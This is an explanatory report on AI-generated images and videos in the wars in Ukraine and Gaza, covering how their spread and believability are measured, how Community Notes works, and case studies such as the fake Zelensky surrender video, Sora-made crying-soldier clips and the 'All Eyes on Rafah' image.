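# AI-generated images in recent wars: how far they spread, whether they were believed, and whether image generators should refuse to make them

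## What counts as an effect, and how it is measured

AI-generated war images, also called synthetic imagery, are pictures and videos of battles, damage, prisoners or leaders made wholly or largely by a generative AI model. They have circulated since 2022 in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the conflicts between Israel, the United States and Iran. A user can make one by typing a sentence. Many generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise that software has added to real pictures step by step. Guided by a written description, a trained model can then turn pure noise into something that looks like a photograph.

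Some people want the companies that run image generators to refuse to depict real, ongoing wars. Whether that is a good rule depends on the images' effects, which raise several questions that need different evidence.

### Four kinds of false war picture

People faked war pictures long before AI. An edited image is a real photograph in which somebody has added, removed or replaced something. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence ministry's technology office, reproduces an early example, a picture of Australian soldiers at the First World War battle of Passchendaele with a doctored sky.

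Miscaptioned footage is authentic footage with a false caption, as when someone reposts a video of a missile strike in Ukraine and says it shows Tel Aviv. The research institute Brookings also puts video game clips in this group. They are a slightly awkward fit because nobody filmed them, but they are also existing material presented with a false caption.

A fully AI-generated image is made without a camera. One example is a fake satellite view of a wrecked radar station. The event it shows may still be real, since people sometimes use fabricated pictures to illustrate real events.

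AI-enhanced photographs are hard to classify. When someone runs a blurred phone picture of a bombed street through an AI sharpening tool, the tool fills in faces and shop signs with invented detail, even though the street and the bombing are real. One fact-checker could reasonably count the picture as an AI fake and another as a real photograph, so their totals would differ even if they checked the same images.

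Fact-checkers can often expose miscaptioned footage by finding the earlier post it came from. Meier points out that generated images remove the need to reuse old material, so they have no earlier post to find.

### Four questions, and the problem of counting

People who discuss the "impact" of these images tend to conflate four questions: how many exist, how often platforms displayed them, whether viewers took them for real, and whether they changed any belief or decision. A large number on one measure doesn't imply a large number on the next. A million fakes could get ten views each, and a fake with ten million views could fool almost nobody. Even the viewers it fooled could keep the beliefs they already had.

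Nobody has a complete count of fake war images, so estimates rely on the ones that somebody flagged. These come from sources such as the archive of a professional fact-checking organisation, or Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which contributors attach corrections to posts. According to the literature review in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), contributors to Community Notes tend to pick posts by influential accounts with large followings, while professional fact-checkers tend to pick posts by less influential ones. Neither source covers fakes that nobody checked.

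Turning notes into a count introduces more errors. Brookings searched the text of notes for terms connected with AI and warned that a note mentioning AI does not prove that anyone used it. Some of these notes will wrongly accuse real photographs of being fake. Such mistakes feed the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing authentic evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. The search terms also included "bot" and "bots", so a note about an automated account could be counted even if no image was involved. The result is also a share of disputed posts on one platform, not of everything people saw about a war.

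### How a Community Note gets onto a post

Since so much of the data comes from Community Notes, it is worth knowing how a note comes to exist.

To join Community Notes, a person must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. Newcomers begin by rating other people's notes. A newcomer's rating score rises when their rating matches the note's final status and falls when it does not. They may start writing notes when their score reaches 5.

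A contributor who finds a post misleading can propose a note, which is a short text with a link to a source. At first only contributors see the proposed note, and X says that its own teams cannot edit it. Ordinary users can request a note, and if enough of them ask about the same post, X alerts the contributors with the best records of writing notes.

Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software scores as 1, 0.5 and 0. X does not simply take the average, because a large political camp could then vote its favourite notes through. It fits a statistical model to the whole mass of past ratings. In its basic form the model looks like this:

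predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software isn't told who is on the left or the right, so it infers each rater's viewpoint from who has agreed with whom before. If thirty people from one camp love a note and thirty from the other hate it, the viewpoint term accounts for that pattern almost entirely, and the helpfulness term stays near zero. If both camps like the note, viewpoint cannot account for the ratings, and the helpfulness term has to rise. The note appears under the post only when the helpfulness term passes a threshold. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, add that the model pulls every note's score toward zero by a fixed penalty. This matters for obscure posts, because a note with few ratings lacks the data to overcome the penalty. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven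 API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, put the minimum at about ten ratings for a note to become Helpful and five for it to become Not Helpful.

Every note has one of three statuses. Notes marked "Currently Rated Helpful" are shown to everyone, and notes marked "Currently Rated Not Helpful" are those that raters rejected. Most notes stay in "Needs More Ratings". *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) explains that this group includes both notes that too few people looked at and notes with plenty of ratings, even mostly good ones, that a filter holds back because the support came from one side. A status can change. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its Helpful status about a day after it was proposed, after the post's author asked his Telegram subscribers to vote it down.

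AI writers now produce about half of the visible notes on Community Notes, though many descriptions still say that volunteers write them. People still do all the rating. X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025. By Indicator's count, eight of them wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, a single AI writer run by X's own team produced 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status, Miller and colleagues report.

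AI note writers make it harder to use Community Notes as a measure over time. Miller and colleagues credit them with helping to raise the daily number of Helpful notes by 86% in about a year, so a rise in notes about AI fakes could come from more fakes, more note writers, or both. X's AI writer also chooses posts partly by predicting which ones will end up with a Helpful note. It therefore favours corrections that raters will accept, which are harder to find in a contested war. The researcher Renée DiResta built an AI note writer for election rumours and found that, on intensely partisan subjects, even well-supported corrections often do not appear (*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, 2026). A post without a note may therefore be true, or it may be a fake that raters could not agree about.

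### Why views are not people

The usual evidence of how far an image spread is the view count, the number of times a platform displayed the post. News reports often turn this into "seen by millions", which is a count of people rather than displays.

According to X's *About view counts*, a person who looks at a post on the web and again on a phone adds two views, and people also add views by looking at their own posts. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts a view in Facebook's Feed only if the item covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. It counts viewers separately, so one person who looks at the same item every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. On YouTube, resting the pointer on a thumbnail until the video starts to play counts as a view from the first frame. Since March 2025, every start or replay of a Short (a brief vertical video)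 has also counted, with no minimum watching time.

A YouTube view, a Facebook view and an X view are different units, so their sum doesn't measure anything in particular.

Adding up views overstates the audience even within one platform, because several accounts usually post the same clip and some people see more than one copy. Suppose three accounts post a fake video and get 4, 3 and 3 million views, and the platform reports that the posts had 2, 1.5 and 1.5 million viewers. The 10 million views came from at most 5 million people, if nobody saw more than one copy, and at least 2 million, if everyone who saw a smaller post also saw the largest. Overlap is probably heavy in wartime, when the people following events most closely see the same clip repeatedly. Researchers seldom have the viewer numbers, so they usually cannot calculate even this range.

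View counts also miss some viewers. X leaves out views of posts embedded on other websites, which is how many newspaper readers see viral videos, and no platform counts views of screenshots shared in private messages. The counts include some people who came because of a debunking and already knew the image was fake.

Meier describes another measure of spread, the breakout scale, which ranks an influence campaign by how many platforms and communities its message reached, with campaigns that reach mainstream media and prominent people at the top. The scale avoids the arithmetic problem but doesn't estimate how many people were involved.

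### Belief, and what follows from it

No platform statistic shows whether viewers took an image for real. For that, researchers have to ask people, in a survey or an experiment.

A typical experiment shows participants a mix of real and fake items and asks them to judge whether each one is real. Suppose one group accepts 80% of the real photographs and 40% of the fakes, and a similar group that has been warned about AI accepts 60% of the real ones and 20% of the fakes. The warned group accepts fewer fakes, but the gap between its two figures is still 40 points. The warning made people more suspicious of everything and no better at telling real from fake. Researchers call that gap discernment, and a study that reports only how many people fell for the fakes cannot measure it.

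The main weakness of detection experiments is their artificial setting. Li and Bakker note that paid participants who judge fact-checks may answer as they think the study expects, and that a controlled study leaves out timing, the platform's interface and limited attention. The same problems apply to experiments on war pictures. People who are asked whether a picture is real will look at it much harder than people scrolling through a feed. Alexios Mantzarlis, the fact-checker who founded Indicator, says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that viewers who could spot a fake if they paused mostly do not pause. Experiments may therefore overstate people's ability to detect fakes, but they may also understate it, because they remove the account name, the replies and the other coverage that people use as clues.

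It is harder still to measure whether an image changed a belief or a decision. The cleanest design randomly assigns people to see the image or not, then asks both groups about the war itself, such as who is winning, who fired first, and whether their government should send help. Such experiments usually measure responses soon after a single exposure, while a real war goes on for months. Ordinary surveys can cover months, but people who saw a given fake often already follow the accounts that post such images, so their opinions may have differed before they saw it. For decisions by voters, donors or commanders, researchers can rarely tell what the person would have done without the image.

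An image can also affect people without fooling them. An animated cartoon that nobody mistakes for footage can still work as propaganda by promoting a view of the war.

### Providers, platforms and provenance marking

A provider is a company that makes or runs an image or video generator. A platform is a service on which people post and see content, such as X, Facebook or TikTok. One company can be both, as Google is with its Gemini models and YouTube, but the two roles come with different powers. A provider can refuse to make an image or video, whoever asks, and a rule to do so is a provider-level restriction. It covers only that provider's generator, so it does not affect miscaptioned footage or images from a model run on someone's own computer.

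A platform acts after the picture exists, whichever tool made it. It can label the post, show it to fewer people, remove it or stop paying the person who posted it. X says it will suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so. In November 2026 it was also testing automatic detection and tagging of AI posts (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026).

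Provenance marking connects the two roles because the generator marks the image as it makes it, so that others can check the AI origin later. The mark can be metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, or an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the picture that software can read. The best-known standard for the metadata is C2PA, which a camera can also use to sign a genuine photograph when it is taken. Marking differs from detection, in which software guesses from the look of an image whether a model made it.

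Marking helps an ordinary viewer only if phones, image models and platforms all support it. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute during the 2026 Iran war that most phones do not sign images, most models do not embed provenance and most platforms do not display it. Metadata is also easy for anyone to remove. A surviving mark is good evidence that a picture came from a generator, but the lack of one is almost no evidence either way, because most real photographs are also unmarked.

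## Ukraine from 2022: the fake surrender video and the AI soldiers that followed

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, when few people could make a realistic video by typing a sentence. Most fake war pictures of those first weeks were of older kinds, such as the doctored photographs and mislabelled clips from video games, films and past events that CNN's Dale recalls in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023), the first study of deepfakes in an active war, notes that even Ukraine's defence ministry tweeted a flight simulator scene that people were sharing as footage of the "Ghost of Kyiv", a mythical fighter pilot. A deepfake is a video in which AI makes a real person seem to say or do something they never did.

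### The surrender video of March 2022

On 16 March 2022, hackers posted a video on the website of Segodnya, a Russian-language Ukrainian tabloid, in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his troops to surrender. They also got into the television channel Ukraine 24. Accounts differ on what the channel's viewers saw. Segodnya said that the video itself went out in a hacked broadcast, according to The Independent's *Facebook removes 'deepfake' video of Ukrainian president*. Ukraine 24's own statement, which the fact-checking site Mimikama translated, mentions only the ticker at the bottom of the screen, which carried the message as text. (Twomey and colleagues date the hack to 14 March, but Ukraine 24 posted its statement on the 16th.)

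The clip ran for about a minute. The fake Zelensky stood at a podium, greeted "Dear Ukrainians! Dear defenders!", said that being president "was not so easy" and announced that the war effort had failed (SiliconANGLE, *Meta takes down deep fake video of Ukrainian president*, 2022). Fortune (2022) described his head as "planted crudely on a pale, motionless body", and the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh, who debunks war fakes, called the video one of the worst deepfakes he had ever seen.

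Zelensky answered the same day with a Facebook video in which he said that Russian soldiers were the ones who should lay down their arms. Meta, which owns Facebook, also removed the fake that day and alerted other platforms. *Deepfake Video Shows Zelensky Asking Ukrainians To Surrender To Russia*, in International Business Times, reported that people had shared the fake widely on Facebook and YouTube, but gave no view count.

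The coverage mentions no soldier who laid down a weapon because of the video and no civilian who acted on it. This is only weak evidence that the video had no effect, since a soldier who wavered for an hour would not have made the news. But a unit's surrender would have, and Russia would have had every reason to publicize it.

The fake's one strength was that it appeared on a genuine Ukrainian news site, since viewers are usually advised to check where a video comes from. But *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*, published by The Quint, reports that the government had warned on 2 March that Russia might fake such a surrender. Viewers who had heard the warning already had an explanation for the strange clip. The platforms also seem to have been ready, as Hatmaker noted in *Meta takes down deepfake of Ukraine's President Zelensky surrendering* (2022).

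The choice of Zelensky also mattered, because Ukrainians knew him and he was in contact with the public and able to deny the story on camera. John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune that the fake "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast", and cautioned that later attempts might be better made. Since the warning, the quick reply and the video's poor quality all coincided, nobody can say which contributed most to the fake's failure. No one has established who made the video either. Much of the press blamed the Russian government, but Twomey and colleagues found no significant evidence that it was behind the hack.

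### What the talk of deepfakes did to real footage

Advance warnings about fakes may lead people to see them where there are none. Twomey and colleagues looked for signs of this on Twitter. They collected 4,869 tweets, excluding retweets, from the first seven months of 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". They removed 1,984 that only passed on news headlines, along with duplicates, bare links, tweets with too little content to interpret and tweets in languages other than English, German and French. This left 1,231 tweets, most of them in English. One researcher did most of the coding, tagging passages by what they expressed, and discussed the tags with the others.

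The researchers tagged 60 cases of people calling real media a deepfake and 11 of people correctly identifying a deepfake. Many of the false accusations concerned a video in which Vladimir Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone because of a glitch in the recording. In another 85 cases, people doubted footage from the war in general. The researchers also tagged 155 references to theories that world leaders were deepfakes and 21 to the idea that the whole war was one.

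The 60-to-11 ratio is less bad than it sounds, because there were only a handful of serious deepfakes and an enormous quantity of real footage, so people making accusations at random would mostly have accused real videos. In a further 25 cases, people pointed out signs that a video was not a deepfake. The study also cannot show that deepfakes caused the distrust. People who already thought the war was a hoax may simply have started using the word "deepfake", and the researchers acknowledge that they could not account for such prior beliefs.

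Almost nobody in the sample had fallen for a real deepfake, but that result was nearly certain because the tweets were found by searching for "deepfake", a word that people who believed the surrender video had no reason to type. The sample also contains no tweets in Ukrainian or Russian, so it provides very little evidence about the people the video was meant to reach.

To make Europeans imagine the war at home, Ukraine published a computer-generated video of Paris being bombed. Some users replied that a government able to make this could also have faked its other evidence. The researchers found only 15 passages expressing this distrust, but they still advise governments that depend on public trust to keep deepfakes out of their own messages. This seems sensible, since such videos achieve little.

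### Soldiers who do not exist

By 2025 the typical AI fake of this war showed an unknown soldier instead of a president. The simplest fakes were still images. Ukrinform reported in *Watchdog warns Ukrainians of social media posts with AI-generated images of soldiers* that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, had warned about posts with AI-generated "photos" of servicemen that asked readers to congratulate them on a birthday or a wedding. These posts made hardly any claim about the war, but the center was concerned that Russia could later use the accounts behind them. It has also said that such pictures serve to boost engagement or collect personal data.

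Then AI video became easy to make. In early November 2025 a clip spread across Europe of a sobbing young man in a Ukrainian uniform. He says that the army is sending him to Chasiv Yar, a town on the front line, and that he doesn't want to die. He also says he is 23 and has been mobilised, but Ukraine does not conscript men under 25.

Several newsrooms traced the clip to an anonymous TikTok account, @fantomoko, which had posted dozens of videos of weeping soldiers, one of them crying blood. Some of the videos carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video generator. This one did not, but according to *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the detection company Sensity AI concluded that the account's videos were made with Sora and that somebody had removed the watermark. A different detection tool also pointed to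 Sora when the Kyiv Independent tried it for *AI soldiers*. Detectors make mistakes, but the watermarks on some of the account's other videos make the attribution fairly safe.

*Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025), by the German public broadcaster DW, has the best figures on reach. DW found the clip in a dozen languages, and the most viral copy, on a Hungarian X account, had at least 1.8 million views. Most of the TikTok account's videos had only a few thousand views, but two had over 800,000, one over 1.5 million and one over 2.1 million. Four clips out of dozens therefore drew nearly all the views, and the maker didn't need to predict which ones would spread.

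The faces belonged to real people. DW identified the 23-year-old as a streamer from St Petersburg. Another recurring face belonged to Aleksei Gubanov, a Russian critic of Putin who lives in New York. He told DW that he had not consented to the videos and had nothing to do with them. Sora's app was supposed to use a person's likeness only with permission, so if Sora made those clips too, that safeguard did not work in his case.

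Like Zelensky, Gubanov publicly denied the videos, but he was far less able to stop them. Most viewers had never heard of him, he could say only that the face was his, and there was no real soldier who could come forward. Some people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, which made things worse. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es (2025) found more than 15 replies in which Grok treated the clip as real, citing among other things its "amateur style".

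### The fake surrenders at Pokrovsk

Videos of whole groups of soldiers surrendering appeared the same month. On 5 November 2025, while Russia was fighting for the city of Pokrovsk, an X account posted three clips with the claim that thousands of Ukrainians were surrendering there. Malashenko (2025), in *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk*, enlarged the picture and found the Sora watermark on them. Some of the men had no faces, and one wore the Ukrainian flag upside down.

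The news agency AFP found dozens of AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering, in languages from Greek to Polish, and traced some to a Russian weekly's website and a Serbian tabloid. In one, a stretcher floats in the air. TikTok deleted the accounts behind the videos, but by then one clip had several million views and more than 300,000 likes, Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of "surrendering" Ukrainian soldiers* (2025). OpenAI told AFP that it had investigated but gave no details.

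Some viewers believed these videos despite signs of fakery such as a levitating stretcher. Myth Detector, in *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers*, found Facebook users who took the clips for real although the Sora watermark was visible, but this doesn't show how many people were fooled. It is harder still to tell whether the videos hurt Ukrainian morale or European support for Ukraine. Ian Garner, who studies Russian propaganda, told AFP that such videos work by "chipping away at Ukrainian morale", but this describes a strategy, not a measured result. Carole Grimaud of Aix-Marseille University said more cautiously that the effect of a single video is difficult to measure and that repetition could possibly change people's perceptions.

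The crying soldier also differs from the 2022 Zelensky video, which made one major claim that Zelensky himself could quickly refute. The soldier illustrates a complaint, that Ukraine drafts men against their will and sends them to die, and people who believe this can go on believing it after learning that he never existed.

### What the monitors counted

Several organisations have tried to measure the scale of all this. They counted very different things.

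The Center for Countering Disinformation recorded 191 Russian operations with AI content in the first months of 2025, with a total of at least 84.5 million views, or about 440,000 per operation, according to Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare*. The total covers several platforms and includes cloned voices and fake news reports as well as AI-generated soldiers. The center is part of the Ukrainian government, and outsiders cannot easily check its count.

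The EU's diplomatic service found AI tools in about one in four of the 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation that it detected worldwide in 2025, with Ukraine as the main target (EEAS (2026) is the service's own annual report). The Odessa Journal, in *Social media flooded as Russian and Chinese AI operations spike across Europe*, put the number of AI incidents at 147, up 259% on 2024, which implies about 41 the year before. The growth is probably real, though the service warns that its cases are a selective sample. An incident also counts if the AI only wrote or translated text. (The share of AI content in European fact-checks is a separate measure.)

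Sensity reported in April 2026 that it had found more than 1,000 similar soldier videos, from which it picked out a core set of 60 made or altered with AI. According to Sensity, new or anonymous accounts post a video on TikTok or Telegram, other accounts copy whatever gets attention to X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and pro-Russian bloggers and websites then pick up the story. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) quotes Sensity's founder, Francesco Cavalli, as saying that no single clip needs to go viral. The TikTok figures suggest, however, that a few clips do go viral, while the rest cost little to make and do not spread. By July 2026 fake Polish soldiers were also criticising Ukraine on social media, and experts in Poland and Ukraine attributed the videos to a Russian-linked campaign, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated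 Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign* (2026).

The largest view count is the least reliable measure of how far fakes spread. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) covers 26 channels with AI scripts, voices and sometimes newsreaders, which mixed real news with inventions such as the total destruction of the port at Mykolaiv. Their lifetime views exceeded 1.8 billion, but one channel accounted for more than a billion of those, some channels were years old before they apparently became content farms in 2025, and much of what they broadcast was true. Views of the invented stories must be far fewer, and nobody has calculated them.

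### Flags on rooftops

The clearest case of AI footage affecting military affairs comes from the Russian side. Soldiers on both sides film themselves raising flags, and analysts who map the front match the background to satellite pictures to work out who holds a village. In June 2026, Russian bloggers and some army units began posting real footage of Ukrainian villages with AI-generated soldiers with flags added. Because the villages in these videos are real, matching the background no longer exposes the fake.

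The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counted at least 35 suspected videos of this kind between June and August 2026 (*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, 2026). Detection software rated at least ten of them as altered, with high confidence. The institute's analysts think the videos are mostly the work of individual bloggers and units, and that some units may be trying to convince their own generals that they have met a deadline. One Russian source claimed that a general dismissed a regimental commander and a battalion commander after their unit published such a video. If this is true, it is a rare case of a war fake with a traceable consequence.

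The software traced the altered footage to Sora and to Seedance, a generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI had closed the Sora app in April 2026, but developers could still use the model through its programming interface, which OpenAI reportedly planned to shut down in September. ISW expects the bloggers to move to Seedance or other models.

### The crying soldier comes back

Fact-checkers exposed the video of the 23-year-old conscript as fake within days in November 2025, and the account that posted it disappeared from TikTok. Lead Stories found in *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) that an account called EyeOfGermany posted the video again on X on 27 August 2026. The new version, 59 seconds long, added dramatic music, scenes presented as recruiters seizing men in the street, and a second weeping soldier, whom a detector also rated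 as probably AI-made. The German caption claimed that rich Ukrainians buy their way out of the draft while the poor go to the front.

A month later, on 29 September, the British charity Full Fact reported that the fake video of the crying soldier was circulating again, this time in a compilation on Facebook (*Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook again* (2026)). It had already debunked the original in *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online*.

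The clip kept circulating without the correction. Deleting the TikTok account did not remove copies elsewhere, and a new edit captioned in another language looks like a new video to people who never saw the first one. The closure of the Sora app four months earlier made no difference because the file already existed. In October 2026 Full Fact also checked an AI video of a mushroom cloud that had circulated since 2025 and that people were now sharing as evidence of Ukrainian military losses (*AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026)).

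## Gaza from 2023: few AI fakes at first, and one image shared by millions

On 7 October 2023 militants from Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel, killing 1,139 people and abducting roughly 240. Israel's response killed at least 20,000 people in Gaza in the first seventy days, according to DFRLab's *Distortion by design* (2023). The flood of AI pictures that many observers expected did not come in the first weeks, although image generators had improved a great deal since the fake Zelensky video.

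### What fact-checkers found in the first weeks

The broadest counts come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which surveys fact-checking organisations every month. For EDMO's *Disinformation about Israel/Hamas conflict flooded the EU in October* (2023), 35 organisations reported 1,576 fact-checks, of which 573 concerned this war. The main technique was to put misleading captions on old pictures and videos, for example passing off Syrian victims as Palestinians. EDMO found some AI images but judged their number too small to matter much.

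The next month, 57 of 1,354 fact-checks, about 4%, involved AI, according to EDMO's *In November, a clear attempt to drive a wedge* (2023). Those fact-checks covered every topic, and several of EDMO's examples concern subjects other than Gaza, such as a cloned voice of Ukraine's top general, so 4% is not the AI share for Gaza. The organisations published 349 fact-checks about the Gaza war that month, so even if all 57 AI cases had been about that war, they would have made up 16%.

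In October 2023, the Indian fact-checkers at BOOM published 68 checks on the war. Jacob (2023), in *October Was Rife With Misinformation About The Israel-Gaza War*, reported that 13% of them, or about nine, involved AI, deepfakes or video games. BOOM had debunked at least seven clips from the military simulation game Arma 3, which would leave about two for AI. One of those was a deepfake of the model Bella Hadid, a critic of Israel, apologising and declaring her support for the country.

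The Associated Press reported in Newsday that most false claims about the war had not needed AI, but that AI pictures of bloodied, abandoned infants had drawn millions of views. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, said in DW's *Fact check* (2023) that two images can have a huge impact if they go "super viral", so the number of fakes isn't what matters.

### The pictures people shared

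One of the best documented AI fakes shows a small child trapped under concrete blocks. The Jerusalem Post's *Fake news exposed* recounts that Aya Isleem, a Palestinian journalist in Gaza, posted it on X on 16 October with the single word "Gaza". A copy on Facebook, with a Bengali caption asking readers to imagine that the baby was theirs, was shared more than 4,000 times. AFP found comments from people who evidently believed the image was real, including one who wanted to rush there and take the baby in their lap.

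AFP exposed the picture with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies. Somebody had posted it on X in February 2023, under a post about relief work after the earthquake in Turkey and Syria. Meier's point that generated images have no earlier post to find therefore holds only for an image's first use. Detection software was less help. One tool gave The Quint a 64% chance that the picture was AI-generated, and another gave 1.6%. The child's left hand, which had too many fingers, was better evidence.

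A second picture, of a man leading five children away from a ruined building, spread further. AFP's *Image of Palestinian carrying children out of rubble shows signs of AI* found one Facebook post with 82,000 shares, and the Chinese embassy in France promoted the image on X. Four experts pointed to misshapen limbs and merged clothes as signs of AI. AFP also noted that no news organisation with photographers in the region had published it, a useful clue because a real photograph that striking would normally be credited to a photographer.

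Both of those images aroused sympathy for Palestinians. DW examined a picture that mainly pro-Israeli accounts were sharing with approval on X and Instagram. It showed soldiers carrying Israeli flags through a bombed-out settlement, and the signs that it was AI-generated were a street that was too clean and ruined buildings that were nearly identical. DW gave no view count, but found that a Bulgarian online newspaper had used the picture to illustrate an article without noticing that it was AI-generated.

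*How Were AI-Generated Images Used During the Israeli War on Gaza?* (2024), by the Arab fact-checking site Misbar, lists more examples from both sides. Pro-Israeli accounts posted AI pictures of a tunnel full of weapons, tanks entering Gaza's streets, and soldiers, one of them headless, celebrating Hanukkah in front of a menorah-shaped building. Arab accounts posted AI pictures of dead Israeli soldiers and bombed vehicles as proof of Palestinian victories. The pictures of the tunnel and the dead soldiers are more serious because people used them as evidence for military claims.

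Misbar writes of "Israeli propaganda" and "occupation forces". The ADL is an American organisation that fights antisemitism, and most of the examples in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and the Israel-Hamas war* are anti-Israeli. Yet both include fakes that favoured their own side. The ADL lists the Hadid deepfake and an AI image of a "tent city" for Israeli refugees, where anti-Israel commenters hoped the camp would be destroyed. Both sources are collections of examples, so they can't show which side made more fakes.

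Some of the pictures were first posted openly as AI images. On 11 October the Turkish outlet GDH posted an image of a child looking at an explosion, with a caption saying AI had generated it. The Quint later found people sharing it as a real scene.

### Did real footage leave AI little room?

Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Poynter (2023) that AI fakes were scarce because wars are so heavily photographed. Anyone who wants a false picture of an explosion or a wounded child can take a real one from Syria or an earlier war in Gaza, which is free and looks authentic. He added that the best lies contain some truth, so an invented picture may not be the most effective choice. DFRLab counted nearly 6,000 Telegram posts from Hamas and allied groups in the first 72 hours alone, so there was plenty of material.

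In the same article, Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, gave two other possible reasons. Generators' restrictions on violent imagery may have slowed production, and the technology could not yet match the quality of real war footage.

If AI images were rare because there was plenty of real footage, they should have stayed rare in Gaza, where there was never a lack of it. If they were rare because the tools were not good enough, they should have become more common as the tools improved.

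Recycled footage kept spreading. In February 2024 an X user captioned an old, unrelated video of a child "Rafah Today", and it drew over 4 million views, VOA reported. In October 2026 people were still using a clip of a "corpse" leaping up at the sound of sirens as evidence that Gazans fake deaths. The clip came from a staged funeral in 2020, reportedly in Jordan, according to Full Fact's *Early pandemic staged funeral procession video wrongly linked to Gaza* (2026).

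AI images became more common. For *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, read 1,200 posts that discussed both Gaza and AI. The share containing images described as AI-made by the people who posted them rose from 5% in October 2023 to 14.8% in September 2024. The share among all posts about Gaza must be much lower, since every post in the sample mentioned AI. These people weren't deceiving anybody, because they said the images were AI-made. ISD also found that accusations of AI fakery, many of them aimed at real photographs, were out of proportion to the deceptive AI content in its sample.

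People also generated pictures of scenes that photographers were covering. In late January 2024, after heavy rain flooded camps in southern Gaza, an AI picture of two boys asleep in the mud under a turquoise blanket was viewed millions of times. Rumor Scanner's *This Image of Two Children Sleeping in Gaza During the Rain* found it on the Instagram account of a Palestinian photojournalist, Mohammad Al Mashri. DW's *Fact check* (2024) noted that similar AI pictures had also appeared on news sites, including the Palestinian Information Center and a regional German outlet. DW published a real photograph of flooding in Rafah beside the fakes.

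Caulfield's argument seems right about faked evidence of a specific event, since an old video of a missile strike can pass as proof of a new one. It seems weak on pictures meant to stand for the whole war, which people may prefer to generate because they can choose exactly what to show. In May 2024, Check Your Fact's *X Image Showing Baby Beside Dead Mother In Rafah Is AI-Generated* (2024) examined a picture of a crying baby with a bloodied face standing in the rubble beside its mother's body. A detector rated it 99% likely to be AI and suggested OpenAI's generator DALL-E as the source. If the detector was right, OpenAI's limits on graphic imagery did not prevent the picture from being made.

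### "All Eyes on Rafah"

The most widely shared AI image of the war appeared the same month. It showed a camp with neat rows of white tents, some spelling out "All Eyes on Rafah", and contained no blood or people.

The words came from Rik Peeperkorn, a World Health Organization representative, who told journalists in February 2024 that "all eyes" were on Rafah, according to The Conversation. Hundreds of thousands of people had fled to the city, in southern Gaza, and Israel was threatening to invade it.

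NPR traced the image's history in *‘All eyes on Rafah’ is the Internet's most viral AI image* (Michigan Public, 2024). Zila AbKa, a 39-year-old science teacher in Malaysian Borneo, asked Microsoft's Image Creator for an image of a camp where white tents spelled out the slogan. She added two watermarks, one with her name and one saying that AI had generated the image. On 14 February she posted it to Prompters Malaya, a Facebook group of about 250,000 mostly Malaysian AI art enthusiasts, and more or less forgot about it.

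On 26 May an Israeli airstrike on Rafah started a fire that killed at least 45 displaced Palestinians, some of them burned alive in their tents, according to witnesses. The next day a very similar picture began to spread on Instagram. It showed more of the camp, with snow-capped mountains behind it, and no longer had AbKa's watermarks. Amirul Shah, a 21-year-old student in Kuala Lumpur, had posted it under the username shahv4012.

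AbKa thinks Shah cropped her picture just above the watermarks and had an AI tool extend the background. She tried this and got a very similar image. Shah told NPR that he had never seen her picture and had made his own, probably with the same generator, though he couldn't remember which. His account is hard to believe, because the letters and the tents around them are identical in the two pictures, and generators almost never produce the same image twice. NPR made dozens of attempts with Microsoft's tool and got nothing close, mostly because the tool could not spell the slogan. Shah blocked a reporter who pressed him on this.

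Shah had posted the picture as a template in Instagram Stories (posts that disappear after a day). Anyone who saw it in a friend's Story could tap an "add yours" button to put the same picture in their own, where their followers would find the same button. Sharing it took seconds. Celebrities including Dua Lipa, Lewis Hamilton and the real Bella Hadid passed it on.

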